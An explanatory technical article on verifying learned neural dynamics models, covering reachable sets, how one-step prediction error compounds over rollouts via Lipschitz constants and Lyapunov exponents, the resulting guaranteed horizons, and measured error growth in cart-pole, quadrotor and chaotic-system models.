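# Reachability analysis and error growth in neural dynamics models

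## Learned dynamics models, rollouts and what a verified safety claim says

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that predicts a system's state one short time step ahead from its present state and the action a controller applies. Roboticists train such models on recorded motion when good equations are hard to find, for instance when a robot arm pushes an object across a table. Reachability analysis, a much older part of control theory, computes the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states, so that an engineer can check whether any reachable state is dangerous. Applied to a neural dynamics model, it can prove that no predicted trajectory reaches a dangerous state for some number of steps. But the predictions tend to drift away from the real system's behavior as the steps add up, so the value of the proof depends on how far they have drifted by the last step it covers.

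### The true map, the learned map and the rollout

The cart-pole is a standard small example. A pole is hinged to a cart on a rail, and a controller drives the cart back and forth to keep the pole from falling. The state x consists of the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from upright, and its angular velocity. The action u is the controller's command to the cart's motor.

The true map f takes a state x and an action u to the real cart-pole's state one step later. Nobody has an exact formula for f, because it depends on details such as the friction of the particular hinge and the slack in the particular belt, which an engineer has to measure by running the machine. The learned map f̂ is a neural network that approximates f, so f̂(x, u) is the predicted next state. The one-step model error ε is the largest distance between f(x, u) and f̂(x, u) over a stated region of states and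 actions. Its value depends on that region. A network trained only on data from nearly upright poles may have a tiny ε for those states and a huge one for a region that includes a pole at 60 degrees.

To look further ahead, one applies f̂ to its own output. Starting from x̂₀ = x₀,

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f̂(x̂ₜ, uₜ),

and the resulting sequence of states is a rollout. No measurement corrects it after the start. *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (2020) gives two reasons why errors can accumulate along the way: small instabilities in the physical system itself, and artefacts of training on short sequences. The controller it proposes can work with a very short planning horizon, which avoids long rollouts altogether.

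### Two kinds of neural feedback loop

A neural feedback loop is a system whose controller, dynamics model or both are neural networks and whose output is fed back as its input. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for loops with a neural controller, while the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) applies it to any closed-loop system with neural-network components. The wider usage covers two different cases. The engineer may have equations of motion and use a network as the controller, or a network may be the dynamics model, with any kind of controller.

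Most published verification work covers systems with known equations and a neural controller. In the 2026 round of the field's annual tool comparison, a fair sample of this work, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, all of which pair written-out dynamics with a neural controller (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In the cart-pole benchmark, the pole is 0.41 m long and weighs 0.08 kg, and the controller has a latency of 0.02 s. The equations set the cart's acceleration to exactly 2 m/s² times the controller's output, which excludes motor lag and wheel slip. Everett and colleagues likewise assume that the system matrices are known, though they allow for noise within known limits. In the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that methods which push sets of states through a system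 depend on highly accurate, deterministic models, and that most of their successes come from small simulated domains such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

Less has been written about the case where the network is the dynamics model. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers for driving and drone tasks so that a verifier can prove them safe for a fixed number of steps. They assume that the transition function is a ReLU network (one built from linear pieces) and that it is "known for verification purposes", on the grounds that such networks can represent many dynamical systems exactly or approximately. When the fit is only approximate, ε is above zero, and the proof applies to a system slightly different from the real one. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified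 Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) run their method on hardware. Their planner rolls out a learned model of a T-shaped object pushed by a robot arm, computes the reachable states for each candidate plan, and replans about ten times a second.

### Reachable sets and the claim in full

The reachable set Rₜ is the set of all states that the system can be in after t steps. Everett and colleagues define it recursively. R₀ is the set X₀ of starting states, and applying the closed-loop map to every state in Rₜ gives Rₜ₊₁. For the cart-pole benchmark, X₀ is a four-dimensional box in which the cart is within 0.1 m of the centre, the pole is within 0.1 radians of upright, and both velocities are within 0.05 of zero.

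Tools cannot compute Rₜ exactly for most nonlinear loops, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of Rₜ and usually more. A method is sound if it never omits a reachable state. A sound method can prove safety because if the over-approximation does not overlap the danger zone, neither does Rₜ. If the over-approximation does overlap the danger zone, the overlap may consist only of states that the system can never enter, so the tool has to return "unknown".

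Simulation has the opposite weakness, because a thousand runs can all end safely and still miss an initial state that leads to a violation. CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, begins most benchmarks by simulating random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, because a simulation alone is not sound. Of the 23 results Sasaki and colleagues list for CORA, 14 are proofs, 7 are refutations and 2 are unknown. One of the unknowns is a spacecraft docking task in which the simulated runs look stable but the computed set grows uncontrollably well before the 40 seconds are over. This growth is a limit of the computation and leaves open whether the controller is safe.

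With these terms the safety claim can stand in full. Let U be the unsafe set and N the horizon, the number of steps that the claim covers. Then:

*For every starting state x₀ in X₀ and every step t from 0 to N, the state xₜ is not in U.*

A verified safety claim must cover every initial state in X₀ and every time step. Testing covers only a sample of X₀, and checking only the final step would miss a cart that went off the end of the rail and came back. Wu and colleagues note that, in their training scheme, a controller that becomes safe at step 50 may become unsafe at step 20, so they keep near-violations from earlier steps in memory and continue training against them.

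Everett and colleagues also let the unsafe set change from step to step, which the cart-pole benchmark requires. Its specification does not constrain the first 8 seconds. From 8 to 10 seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must each stay within 0.001 of zero. At 0.02 s a step, 10 seconds is 500 steps. CORA proved this claim only after the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its size in each of the four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume. The result still holds for every x₀ in X₀, but X₀ is much smaller, and a reader who skips its definition will think the result stronger than it is.

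### Whose state?

The sentence above contains an ambiguous phrase, "the state xₜ". Suppose a controller π chooses the action from the current state. If the verifier works on a learned model, the phrase means x̂ₜ, where

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f̂(x̂ₜ, π(x̂ₜ)).

If the claim is about the machine, the phrase means the xₜ that follows

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

The two claims are worded identically, but neither implies the other. A proof of the claim about the model uses the weights of f̂ and π but not f, so it would be unchanged if the training data had come from a different cart. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold "with respect to the learned dynamics" and suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error to the reachable sets as a further step. They also compare their computed sets with trajectories of the true dynamics from sampled starts and find close agreement, which is good empirical evidence.

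Loops with known equations require similar but less stringent care, since equations are models too. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that dynamics are typically hard to pin down because real physics may be less clean than the formulas. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) distinguishes the "nominal" system model used for analysis from the "actual" system, which may be a real machine or a detailed simulator.

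Extending a safety claim from the model to the real system also requires a bound on the prediction error. The tolerance τ is the largest prediction error for which the claim still holds in the real system, often the distance between the model's reachable sets and U. Suppose the rail ends 0.5 m from the centre, and a verifier has proved that the model's cart stays within 0.42 m for 100 steps. Then τ is 0.08 m. If the predicted position is off by less than 0.08 m at each of those steps, the real cart stays on the rail as well. If the error first exceeds 0.08 m at step 60, the proof is still valid for the model up to step 100, but it guarantees the real cart's safety only up to step 59. This error is the error of the whole rollout, which includes the controller's reaction to it. The controller π responds to xₜ on the real machine and to x̂ₜ in the rollout, so the two may soon receive different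 commands.

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI rest on claims of this form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that marks which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that a cart-pole controller never commands more than full power, but not that the pole stays up. The paper also gives a rule for applying a proof to the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and the cart-pole's 500 steps, this is about 61%. The rule treats the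 model as either right or wrong at each step, but a neural dynamics model is more often slightly wrong at nearly every step, which calls for measuring how far its predicted states are from the real ones.

### What widens the answer

Four quantities make the final set of possible states larger than a single predicted point.

Sensors are imperfect, so the verifier starts from a box of possible states. Shen and Chou use a box around the estimated starting state to represent uncertainty from sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances. This is appropriate for a one-time error in a sensor reading, but a modelling error recurs at every step, so a box at the start covers it only if someone has shown that the box is large enough for all of those errors together.

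The model's one-step error ε is the only one of the four quantities that measures the difference between f̂ and f. A verification result that leaves out ε is correct for the model f̂ but may not hold for the real system f.

The computed sets are loose because of how they are calculated. Shen and Chou computed the reachable set of a ten-joint robot arm over 100 steps and got a horizontal spread of 0.84 for the position of its tip. Sampling 100,000 starting states gave 0.48, but sampling can miss extreme states, so the true spread lies between the two figures. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces and treating each separately reduced the computed spread to 0.74, so a good part of the excess was an artefact of the method. Looseness also tends to grow with the horizon because, as Wu and colleagues explain, N steps of the model amount to one network N times as deep, and for a fixed amount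 of computation the bounds on a deeper network are looser.

Rounding in arithmetic usually causes the smallest error. Computers usually store numbers to about sixteen significant digits, and a bound rounded the wrong way is no longer guaranteed to hold. Interval arithmetic avoids this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and rounding them outwards. JuliaReach, another of the tools in the 2026 comparison, uses interval arithmetic to analyse the equations of motion.

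### How far one step can stretch a difference

How much these quantities matter after many steps depends on how much the map stretches or shrinks small differences. Measuring this requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences into a single length. The Euclidean norm gives the straight-line distance, and the maximum norm gives the largest absolute difference in the list. The Lipschitz constant L of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, measured in the chosen norm.

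The benchmark's cart-pole shows how the Lipschitz constant L depends on the norm. Without friction and with the cart held still, the benchmark's constants give a nearly upright pole an angular acceleration of about 30.6 times its angle. The discrete-time rule that Sasaki and colleagues use adds to each value its rate of change times the step. With a step of 0.02 s, the new angle is the old angle plus 0.02 times the angular velocity, and the new angular velocity is the old one plus 0.612 times the angle. If two poles differ by 0.01 radians in angle and 0.01 radians per second in angular velocity, one step later they differ by 0.0102 and 0.0161. Their distance in the maximum norm has grown by a factor of 1.61. No other pair of states gives a larger factor, so L is 1.61 in this norm. In the Euclidean norm, the same map has an L of about 1.36. A Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete without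 its norm, and converting one of the two entries from radians to degrees would also change it.

Both values are above 1, as expected for an object that is falling over. A map with L below 1 is a contraction, which brings any two states closer together. A good controller can sometimes make the closed loop a contraction, at least near the upright position and in a suitable norm. An error that f̂ makes at one step is a difference between two states, so without such a controller, each later step can multiply it by a factor of up to L.

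## How one-step error grows over a rollout, and the horizon it leaves

A verifier can use the one-step error ε, the Lipschitz constant L and the tolerance τ to calculate a number of steps for which the rollout's error is guaranteed to stay within τ. This takes one line of arithmetic, so the verifier can do it before computing any reachable sets.

### The error recursion

Let e(n) be the distance between the predicted state x̂ₙ and the real state xₙ after n steps in which the model and the real system receive the same actions. To bound e(n+1), one compares both next states with a third point, f̂(xₙ, uₙ), the model's prediction from the real state. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

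e(n+1) ≤ ‖f̂(x̂ₙ, uₙ) − f̂(xₙ, uₙ)‖ + ‖f̂(xₙ, uₙ) − f(xₙ, uₙ)‖.

In the first term the same map acts on two states that lie e(n) apart, so the term is at most L·e(n), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f̂ with respect to the state. In the second term both maps start from the same state, so the term is at most ε. This gives the error recursion:

e(n+1) ≤ L·e(n) + ε.

If the rollout starts from exactly the right state, then e(0) = 0, e(1) ≤ ε, e(2) ≤ ε + Lε, and e(3) ≤ ε + Lε + L²ε. Each error picks up a factor of L for every step since it arose. After n steps the total is a geometric series:

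e(n) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply nε when L = 1. An error e(0) in the starting state, from a sensor for instance, adds Lⁿe(0).

The bound is old. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) restates it for models that predict a compressed version of the state and calls it "classical in spirit". No one can tighten it without further assumptions. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) give a one-dimensional example in which the true map is Kx and the model is Kx + ε. The model makes the same error, ε, at every step, and after n steps the accumulated error equals the bound exactly. Errors in varying directions partly cancel, but ε limits only their size, so a guarantee cannot rely on cancellation.

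The derivation also requires the real trajectory to stay inside the region where ε holds, because its second term compares the two maps at the real state. A verifier can check this step by step. The real state lies within e(n) of the predicted one, so if the region contains every state within that distance of the prediction, ε holds for one more step.

### From an error bound to a horizon

The horizon is the largest N for which the error bound stays within the tolerance. Setting ε(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1) equal to τ and solving for N gives

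N = ln(1 + (L − 1)τ/ε) / ln L,

rounded down to a whole number. The table gives the horizon for a tolerance of τ = 0.1, with one model whose ε is 0.001 and another that is ten times more accurate.

| L | Steps at ε = 0.001 | Steps at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 25 | 48 |
| 1.01 | 69 | 240 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit |

When L is above 1, the number of usable steps grows only logarithmically with the model's accuracy. At L = 1.1, the tenfold better model gains 23 steps, for a total of 48, and it would have to be a hundred times more accurate still to reach 96. At L = 2, a tenfold improvement adds about three steps. The cart-pole benchmark in the previous section runs for 500 steps. To cover them at L = 1.1 with the same tolerance, ε would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²³, which is so far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic that no amount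 of training data will produce such a model.

At L = 1 old errors neither grow nor shrink, and the horizon is just τ/ε.

When L is below 1, each old error shrinks as new ones arrive, and their sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L). For L = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, this ceiling is 0.01, so the error stays within tolerance at every step. The horizon formula then contains the logarithm of a negative number, because the bound never reaches τ. A contraction still has a finite guaranteed horizon if the tolerance is below the ceiling. For τ = 0.005, that horizon is 6 steps.

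### What the controller and the time step do to L

With a controller π in the loop, the model and the machine no longer receive the same actions. The recursion still holds if L is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map from x to f̂(x, π(x)). For a deterministic controller, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) bounds this constant by Lₛ + Lₐ·L_π, where Lₛ and Lₐ limit how much the next state changes per unit change in the state and in the action, and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the controller.

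The bound can be very loose because it uses only the sizes of the three factors. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + 0.2u and the controller applies u = −3x. Combining the separate constants gives L = 1.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7, which leaves 8 steps at τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. But the controller counteracts the deviation, so the closed loop is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. With its constant of 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.002, which is below τ, and the horizon is unlimited. For a stabilised system, an L assembled from separate constants for the dynamics and the controller can therefore give a horizon of only a few steps when the actual horizon is unlimited.

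A shorter time step brings L closer to 1. Fan and Ramadge work this out for a body with a position and a velocity, where L exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the step. The horizon then contains more steps, but each covers less time. For example, a system with L = 1.1 and ε = 0.001 at a step of 0.02 s has a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second. Halving the step reduces L to about 1.05. If ε also halves, the horizon becomes 49 steps, which is still about half a second. If ε stays at 0.001, perhaps because the noise in the training data does not shrink with the step, the horizon shrinks to 0.36 s (36 steps).

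### Models that predict probabilities

Many learned models return a probability distribution over next states, because the system is random or the training data leave the next state uncertain. The recursion then needs a distance between distributions, and Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. When each distribution puts all its weight on a single state, it equals the distance between the two states, so the recursion reduces to the deterministic one.

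Their theorem covers models that choose at random among several deterministic maps, with probabilities that depend on the action but not on the state. In a grid world, for instance, the action "up" may move a robot up with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. The constant K_F is the largest Lipschitz constant among the component maps. In the grid it is 2, since an obstacle can hold one of two neighbouring robots in place while the other moves a cell further away. Let K_T be the Lipschitz constant of the real system, and let Δ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the real distribution after one step, over all states and actions. For any fixed sequence of n actions, Asadi and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the real distribution is at most

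Δ(1 + K̄ + … + K̄ⁿ⁻¹), where K̄ = min(K_F, K_T).

This bound is the same geometric series, but with the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. The derivation above used f̂(xₙ, uₙ), the model applied to the real state, as its intermediate term, so it multiplied the old error by the model's constant. If we instead use f(x̂ₙ, uₙ), the real system applied to the predicted state, we multiply the old error by the real system's constant, and the new error is the one-step error at the predicted state. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one is too.

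A model with a large Lipschitz constant does not necessarily make bad long-range predictions. Suppose a network's constant K_F is 5 and the real system's constant K_T is 1.1. If the network is accurate to ε everywhere, each step multiplies the existing error by at most 1.1 and adds at most ε. An engineer can compute a bound on K_F from the network's weights, but K_T is harder to bound because the real system's equations are unknown.

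### Why a contractive model is no escape

The theorem's bound uses the smaller of the two constants, so an engineer could cap the rollout error forever by training the model to be a contraction, whatever the real system does. But this constraint increases the one-step error ε.

Suppose the real map is linear with factor K, so that it stretches every distance by K, over a region of width D. Take the two states at opposite ends of the region. The real system sends them to points KD apart. A model with a smaller factor k can send them to points at most kD apart. The model's two predictions are therefore too close together by at least (K − k)D, and it has to make up this shortfall as error at the two ends. Even if it divides the error equally between them,

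ε ≥ (K − k)D/2.

For K = 1.1, k = 0.95 and D = 1, ε is at least 0.075. Even at that minimum, the error ceiling ε/(1 − k) is 1.5, which is wider than the region itself. With τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees only one step, because it reaches 0.146 after two. For the model in the table with L = 1.1 and ε = 0.001, it guarantees 25 steps. A contractive model can reach ε = 0.001 only over a region about 0.013 wide. The same argument applies to nonlinear systems wherever the real map sends some pair of states D apart to points KD apart.

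The contractive model also predicts that nearby trajectories converge when the real ones can separate. Two real trajectories that start 0.01 apart can be 0.108 apart after 25 steps, while the model's predictions for them are within 0.003 of each other. A proof about this model could easily conclude that all trajectories settle in a safe region. Adding a stabilising controller, by contrast, changes the closed-loop behavior of the real machine, so a model of the stabilised machine can be both contractive and accurate.

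Asadi and colleagues saw such a trade-off in simulation. They trained neural network models of a cart-pole and a pendulum with different caps on the weights, which limit the Lipschitz constant. They then trained controllers inside the learned models and ran them in the original simulators. An intermediate cap gave the best controllers on both tasks.

Predicting the distant state in one jump also keeps errors from compounding. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares this approach with step-by-step rollout using the same series. A direct model has the better bound whenever its endpoint error is smaller than ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which is 0.098 for 25 steps at L = 1.1 and ε = 0.001. But longer jumps are harder to approximate. If each real step stretches distances by a factor of 1.1, 25 steps stretch them by a factor of 10.8. By the argument about contractive models, a network then needs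 a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.6 to keep its endpoint error below 0.098 over a region of width 1. A safety claim also covers every step up to N, so the verifier would need an accurate jump to each of them.

### Total variation, where errors only add

Errors in probabilistic models never multiply when measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. If the distance between the model's distribution and the real one is 0.01, and the model's probability of being in the unsafe set U is 0.002, the real probability is at most 0.012.

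Let η be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution after one step, over all states and actions. The recursion has the same two terms as before, but the stretching factor is now 1 for every system, including chaotic ones. When the same transition rule acts on two distributions, the probability they share evolves identically and stays shared, so the distance between them cannot grow. Each step adds at most η, so the distance after n steps is at most nη. If η is 0.0001, for example, the distance stays within 0.01 for at least 100 steps.

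Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, sharpen this by tracking the probability that the true and predicted distributions share. At least a fraction 1 − η of it remains after each step, so at least (1 − η)ⁿ remains after n steps and the distance is at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. When nη is small, the two bounds nearly agree. For 100 steps at η = 0.0001, the sharper bound is 0.00995 and nη is 0.01. After 10,000 steps, nη has reached 1 and is useless, while the sharper bound is 0.63. A two-state example attains the sharper bound exactly. The real system always stays in the first state, while the model moves to the second with probability η at each step and stays there.

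The factor (1 − η)ⁿ has the same form as the (1 − p)ⁿ rule by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in the previous section, which treats a model as either right or wrong at each step. A probabilistic model with a total variation error of η fits that description because we can pair its random draws with the real system's so that, from the same state, the two draws differ with probability at most η. Paired runs that have not yet differed have matched at every step so far, so the bound applies to whole trajectories and hence to the chance of entering U within n steps.

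In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards, this kind of result is called the simulation lemma, after work by Kearns and Singh (2002). The lemma bounds how far the expected total reward in the model can be from that in the real system. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this difference grows with the square of the horizon, because the probability error grows linearly and the total reward adds it up over all the steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the finite-horizon version in Lobel and Parr amounts to ηH(H − 1)/2 over H steps, if the model's rewards are exact. With η = 0.0001 and 100 steps, it is about 0.5, out of a possible total of 100. Luo and colleagues say this growth is why some researchers use learned models only for rollouts of fewer than about ten steps. They also count it as a weakness of the lemma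 that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's tightness result as a reason to work on how models are trained, since better analysis could tighten the bound very little.

An error bound that grows linearly instead of exponentially requires the one-step error to be small in total variation, which is a much stricter condition because total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Fan and Ramadge observe that if two deterministic maps send a state to different points, the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1, the largest possible value, however close the points are. Asadi and colleagues give another example, in which a system randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁ and a model uses c₂ instead. If the resulting distributions do not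 overlap, their total variation distance is 1 however close c₂ is to c₁, while their Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

Total variation helps little when the system has only a little noise. Suppose the real next position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the model's curve has the same width but a centre that is off by 0.001. In ordinary distance, this is the good model from the table. In total variation, its one-step error η is 0.38, which exceeds a budget of 0.01 on the first step. To bring η down to 0.0001, the two centres would have to agree to within 0.00000025. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same offset of 0.001 would give an η of 0.0004, and the error would stay within the budget for 25 steps. Total variation is therefore useful for systems whose own randomness is much larger than the model's errors. Most robots and vehicles with good sensors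 are nearly deterministic over a few hundredths of a second, so the verifier still needs the bound that depends on L.

### Typical growth and the Lyapunov exponent

The error recursion applies the worst-case stretch L at every step, as if the trajectory were always where stretching is greatest and its error always pointed in the most stretched direction. Real trajectories move through regions that stretch errors by different amounts. For example, a one-dimensional map might stretch distances by 2 in some places and by 1.03 elsewhere, with trajectories spending a tenth of their steps in the former. Its L is 2, so the guaranteed horizon is 6 steps. But stretching factors multiply along a trajectory, so typical growth depends on the average of their logarithms, 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 1.03 = 0.096. This corresponds to a factor of 1.10 per step and a typical horizon of 25 steps.

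This average is the Lyapunov exponent of the map. For a general system, let two trajectories start a tiny distance δ(0) apart and let δ(n) be their distance after n steps. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average

λ = lim (1/n) ln(δ(n)/δ(0)) as n → ∞,

where δ(0) is so small that the distance stays tiny throughout. A system with several state variables has one exponent for each, and λ means the largest, which almost every small difference ends up following. No step can stretch a distance by more than L, so λ is never larger than ln L. Unlike L, the exponent does not depend on the norm, because switching norms changes a distance by at most a constant factor, which disappears from the average as n grows.

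An error δ₀ in the starting state grows roughly as δ₀e^{λn}. It reaches a tolerance Δ when e^{λn} = Δ/δ₀, so a forecast is good for about

n ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

steps. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject in physics, call this the predictability time and note that it depends only very weakly on δ₀ and Δ. Better measurements of the starting state hardly extend it, for the same logarithmic reason that made a tenfold better model worth so few steps.

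A learned model makes a new error at every step as well. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, adds these up by putting e^λ in the place of L, which gives an error of about ε(1 + e^λ + … + e^{λ(n−1)}) and a horizon of

N ≈ (1/λ) ln(1 + (e^λ − 1)τ/ε).

When λ is close to zero, this becomes the linear budget τ/ε. Wang checked the estimate on simulated manipulation tasks, most of which had λ close to zero. The estimated horizon did not exceed the measured one in any of 50 audits, though the horizons were at most 8 steps. Wang describes the result as an audit of the tested distribution and "not a global worst-case reachability bound", because it uses a median one-step error and a measured growth rate, and a proof would need upper bounds on both.

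The previous section's nearly upright pole, with its cart held still, shows how L and λ differ. In the maximum norm its map has L = 1.61, and the difference between states that it stretches most has equal entries for angle and angular velocity. One step later the entries are no longer equal. After several steps almost any difference has a velocity entry about 5.5 times its angle entry, and each further step multiplies it by only 1.11, so λ is ln 1.11, about 0.105 per step. For τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula with L guarantees 8 steps, and the estimate with λ gives 23. The pole is simple enough to calculate the correct horizon. The worst possible model overshoots both the angle and the angular velocity by 0.001 at every step, and its error is 0.096 after 15 steps and 0.111 after 16. The correct horizon is therefore 15 steps, nearly twice what the formula with L guarantees. The estimate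 with λ is too long because it leaves out the extra stretching in the first few steps, and by step 23 the worst model's error has reached 0.28.

The exponent alone generally cannot prove safety. As Boffetta and colleagues emphasise, it describes typical trajectories, followed for infinite time, with infinitesimally small differences. A safety claim covers every starting state in X₀, including atypical ones, over a finite number of steps and with an error that may grow as large as τ. *Certified World Models* (2026) tries to close this gap by computing a sound upper bound on a learned model's exponent from the model alone. The bound is close to the true value for the cat map, a textbook chaotic system that stretches space by the same factor and in the same direction everywhere. On a system whose stretching directions rotate, the bound was 3.16 times the true value, which would cut the horizon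 to roughly a third. The method detects this failure and falls back on a statistical estimate, which gave a horizon of 10 steps when the true horizon was 13.

The horizon computed from L is safe to rely on if L and ε are true upper bounds. The horizon computed from λ is a quick way to check, when planning a verification, whether the claim covers too many steps. If this horizon is far shorter than the claim requires, ordinary model errors will probably exceed τ before the last step, even if the reachable sets are computed more tightly.

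## Measured error growth in learned models, and training meant to slow it

The error recursion gives an upper bound on how fast a rollout's error can grow, but a trained network's error may grow far more slowly. Researchers have measured this growth on systems ranging from three-variable linear equations to flying robots. The growth rate depends mainly on the system the network imitates and much less on the kind of network.

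### What drives the growth

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on a linear system whose stability they could set in advance. The system has three state variables and follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ plus a little noise. A has ρ in every diagonal entry, random numbers between −1 and 1 above the diagonal, and zeros below it. Over many steps, A multiplies differences between states by about ρ per step, so λ is ln ρ.

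When ρ was well below 1, the rollout error soon leveled off, and below 0.25 the exact value of ρ hardly mattered. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast for the researchers to plot.

The error can level off even when L is above 1. For example, if ρ and the three entries above the diagonal are all 0.5, the system has L = 1.5 in the maximum norm. The recursion then allows an error of 8.1ε after four steps, and its bound grows faster with each further step. But the system amplifies errors only temporarily, and the powers of A give an actual worst case of 8ε for rollouts of any length.

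Noise raised the level of the error but did not make rollouts diverge faster. This fits the recursion, where noise acts like a larger ε and does not change L. The number of state variables also had little effect on the growth rate. Errors grew much faster when Lambert and colleagues went from 3 variables to 81, but only because the larger matrices also stretched differences more. Once they capped that stretching, the larger systems had a higher starting error but the same growth rate. Unpredictable actions did more harm because the matrix B changed from one trajectory to the next, so no network could learn what an action would do. Removing the actions cut the squared error about a hundredfold.

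Lambert and colleagues also compared model types on a simulated cart-pole, robot arm and quadrotor. The networks predicted either the next state or the change in state, and were used singly or in ensembles that output probabilities. No type was best on every system. On the linear system, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks. Its error never compounds because it equals the size of the state. A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence of a good model, and they note that most of their curves flattened only after the predictions had become useless for control.

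They found that the one-step error also varies along a trajectory. In simulation, it fell as the controllers brought the robots to rest near their targets, where training data is dense. A verifier who measures ε only near the target will underestimate it for the first few steps, when the robot is still far away.

Data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, recorded at two control frequencies, gave better predictions at the lower frequency, even though each step covered more time. This would be expected if sensor noise keeps ε from shrinking with the time step.

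### Four kinds of growth in one system

Parts of a single system can have very different horizons. *Certified World Models* tests this with a four-part artificial system. A network learned to predict one step, and its rollouts then ran for 90 steps under a range of tolerances.

| Part of the system | What it does at each step | Steps within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved | keeps its value | 90, but about 40–90 at the strictest tolerance |
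| Contracting | shrinks differences to 0.75 of their size | 90 at every tolerance |
| Neutral | rotates, keeping distances the same | 90, but about 40–90 at the strictest tolerance |
| Chaotic | doubles an angle | 3–10 |

Doubling an angle doubles any small error in it, so the true Lyapunov exponent of the chaotic part is ln 2, or about 0.693. The network's exponent was between 0.690 and 0.692 in three training runs. The network therefore amplifies small errors at nearly the same rate as the real system, which a small one-step error alone does not ensure.

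The paper writes ε for the tolerance τ in this experiment. Each time τ grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), the chaotic part gained 1.3 to 1.6 steps, close to the 1/λ = 1.44 that the horizon formula predicts. Doubling the tolerance therefore adds about one step, and going from 3 steps to 10 would require a tolerance about 128 times as large.

A learned model conserves a quantity only approximately, so the conserved part stays within the strictest tolerance, 0.005, for a limited number of steps. If the value drifts by at most η per step, it is off by at most nη after n steps. A drift of 0.000125 per step can therefore reach the tolerance in 40 steps. This linear bound holds even when the rest of the system is chaotic, so a claim about a conserved quantity such as energy may hold for much longer than a claim about the full state.

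### What the certificate assumes

The paper's central guarantee is that rollout error is identical for a scene and all its rotated copies, though not that the error is small. The theorem assumes that the network and the encoder that supplies its states are exactly equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. For example, rotating a scene rotates the predicted scene by the same angle. The theorem also assumes that the real system has the same symmetry and that the transformation preserves distances between encoded states.

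If the symmetry is only approximate, a second theorem bounds the difference between the errors of two copies, but again doesn't bound either error by itself. It relies on a linear approximation of the network near the rollout and a fixed stretching factor for each part of the state. Checking whether a prediction stays within τ still requires a separate bound on ε.

The sound bound on λ in the previous section instead requires a region that the model's trajectories never leave and a limit on how quickly the network's derivatives change across that region. For learned models of several standard chaotic systems, that limit was too large to give a usable bound. The statistical estimate used in place of the bound exceeded the true horizon in at least three of nine test cases.

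### Recent measurements on chaotic systems and world models

On natural chaotic systems, ordinary networks come close to the right growth rate. *Certified World Models* includes three networks trained on the Lorenz equations, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection. Their growth exponents were 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977 per unit of time, against a true value of 0.906. For the Rössler equations, whose exponent is only about 0.07, an undertrained network's exponent was 44% too high. Further training reduced the error to about 8%.

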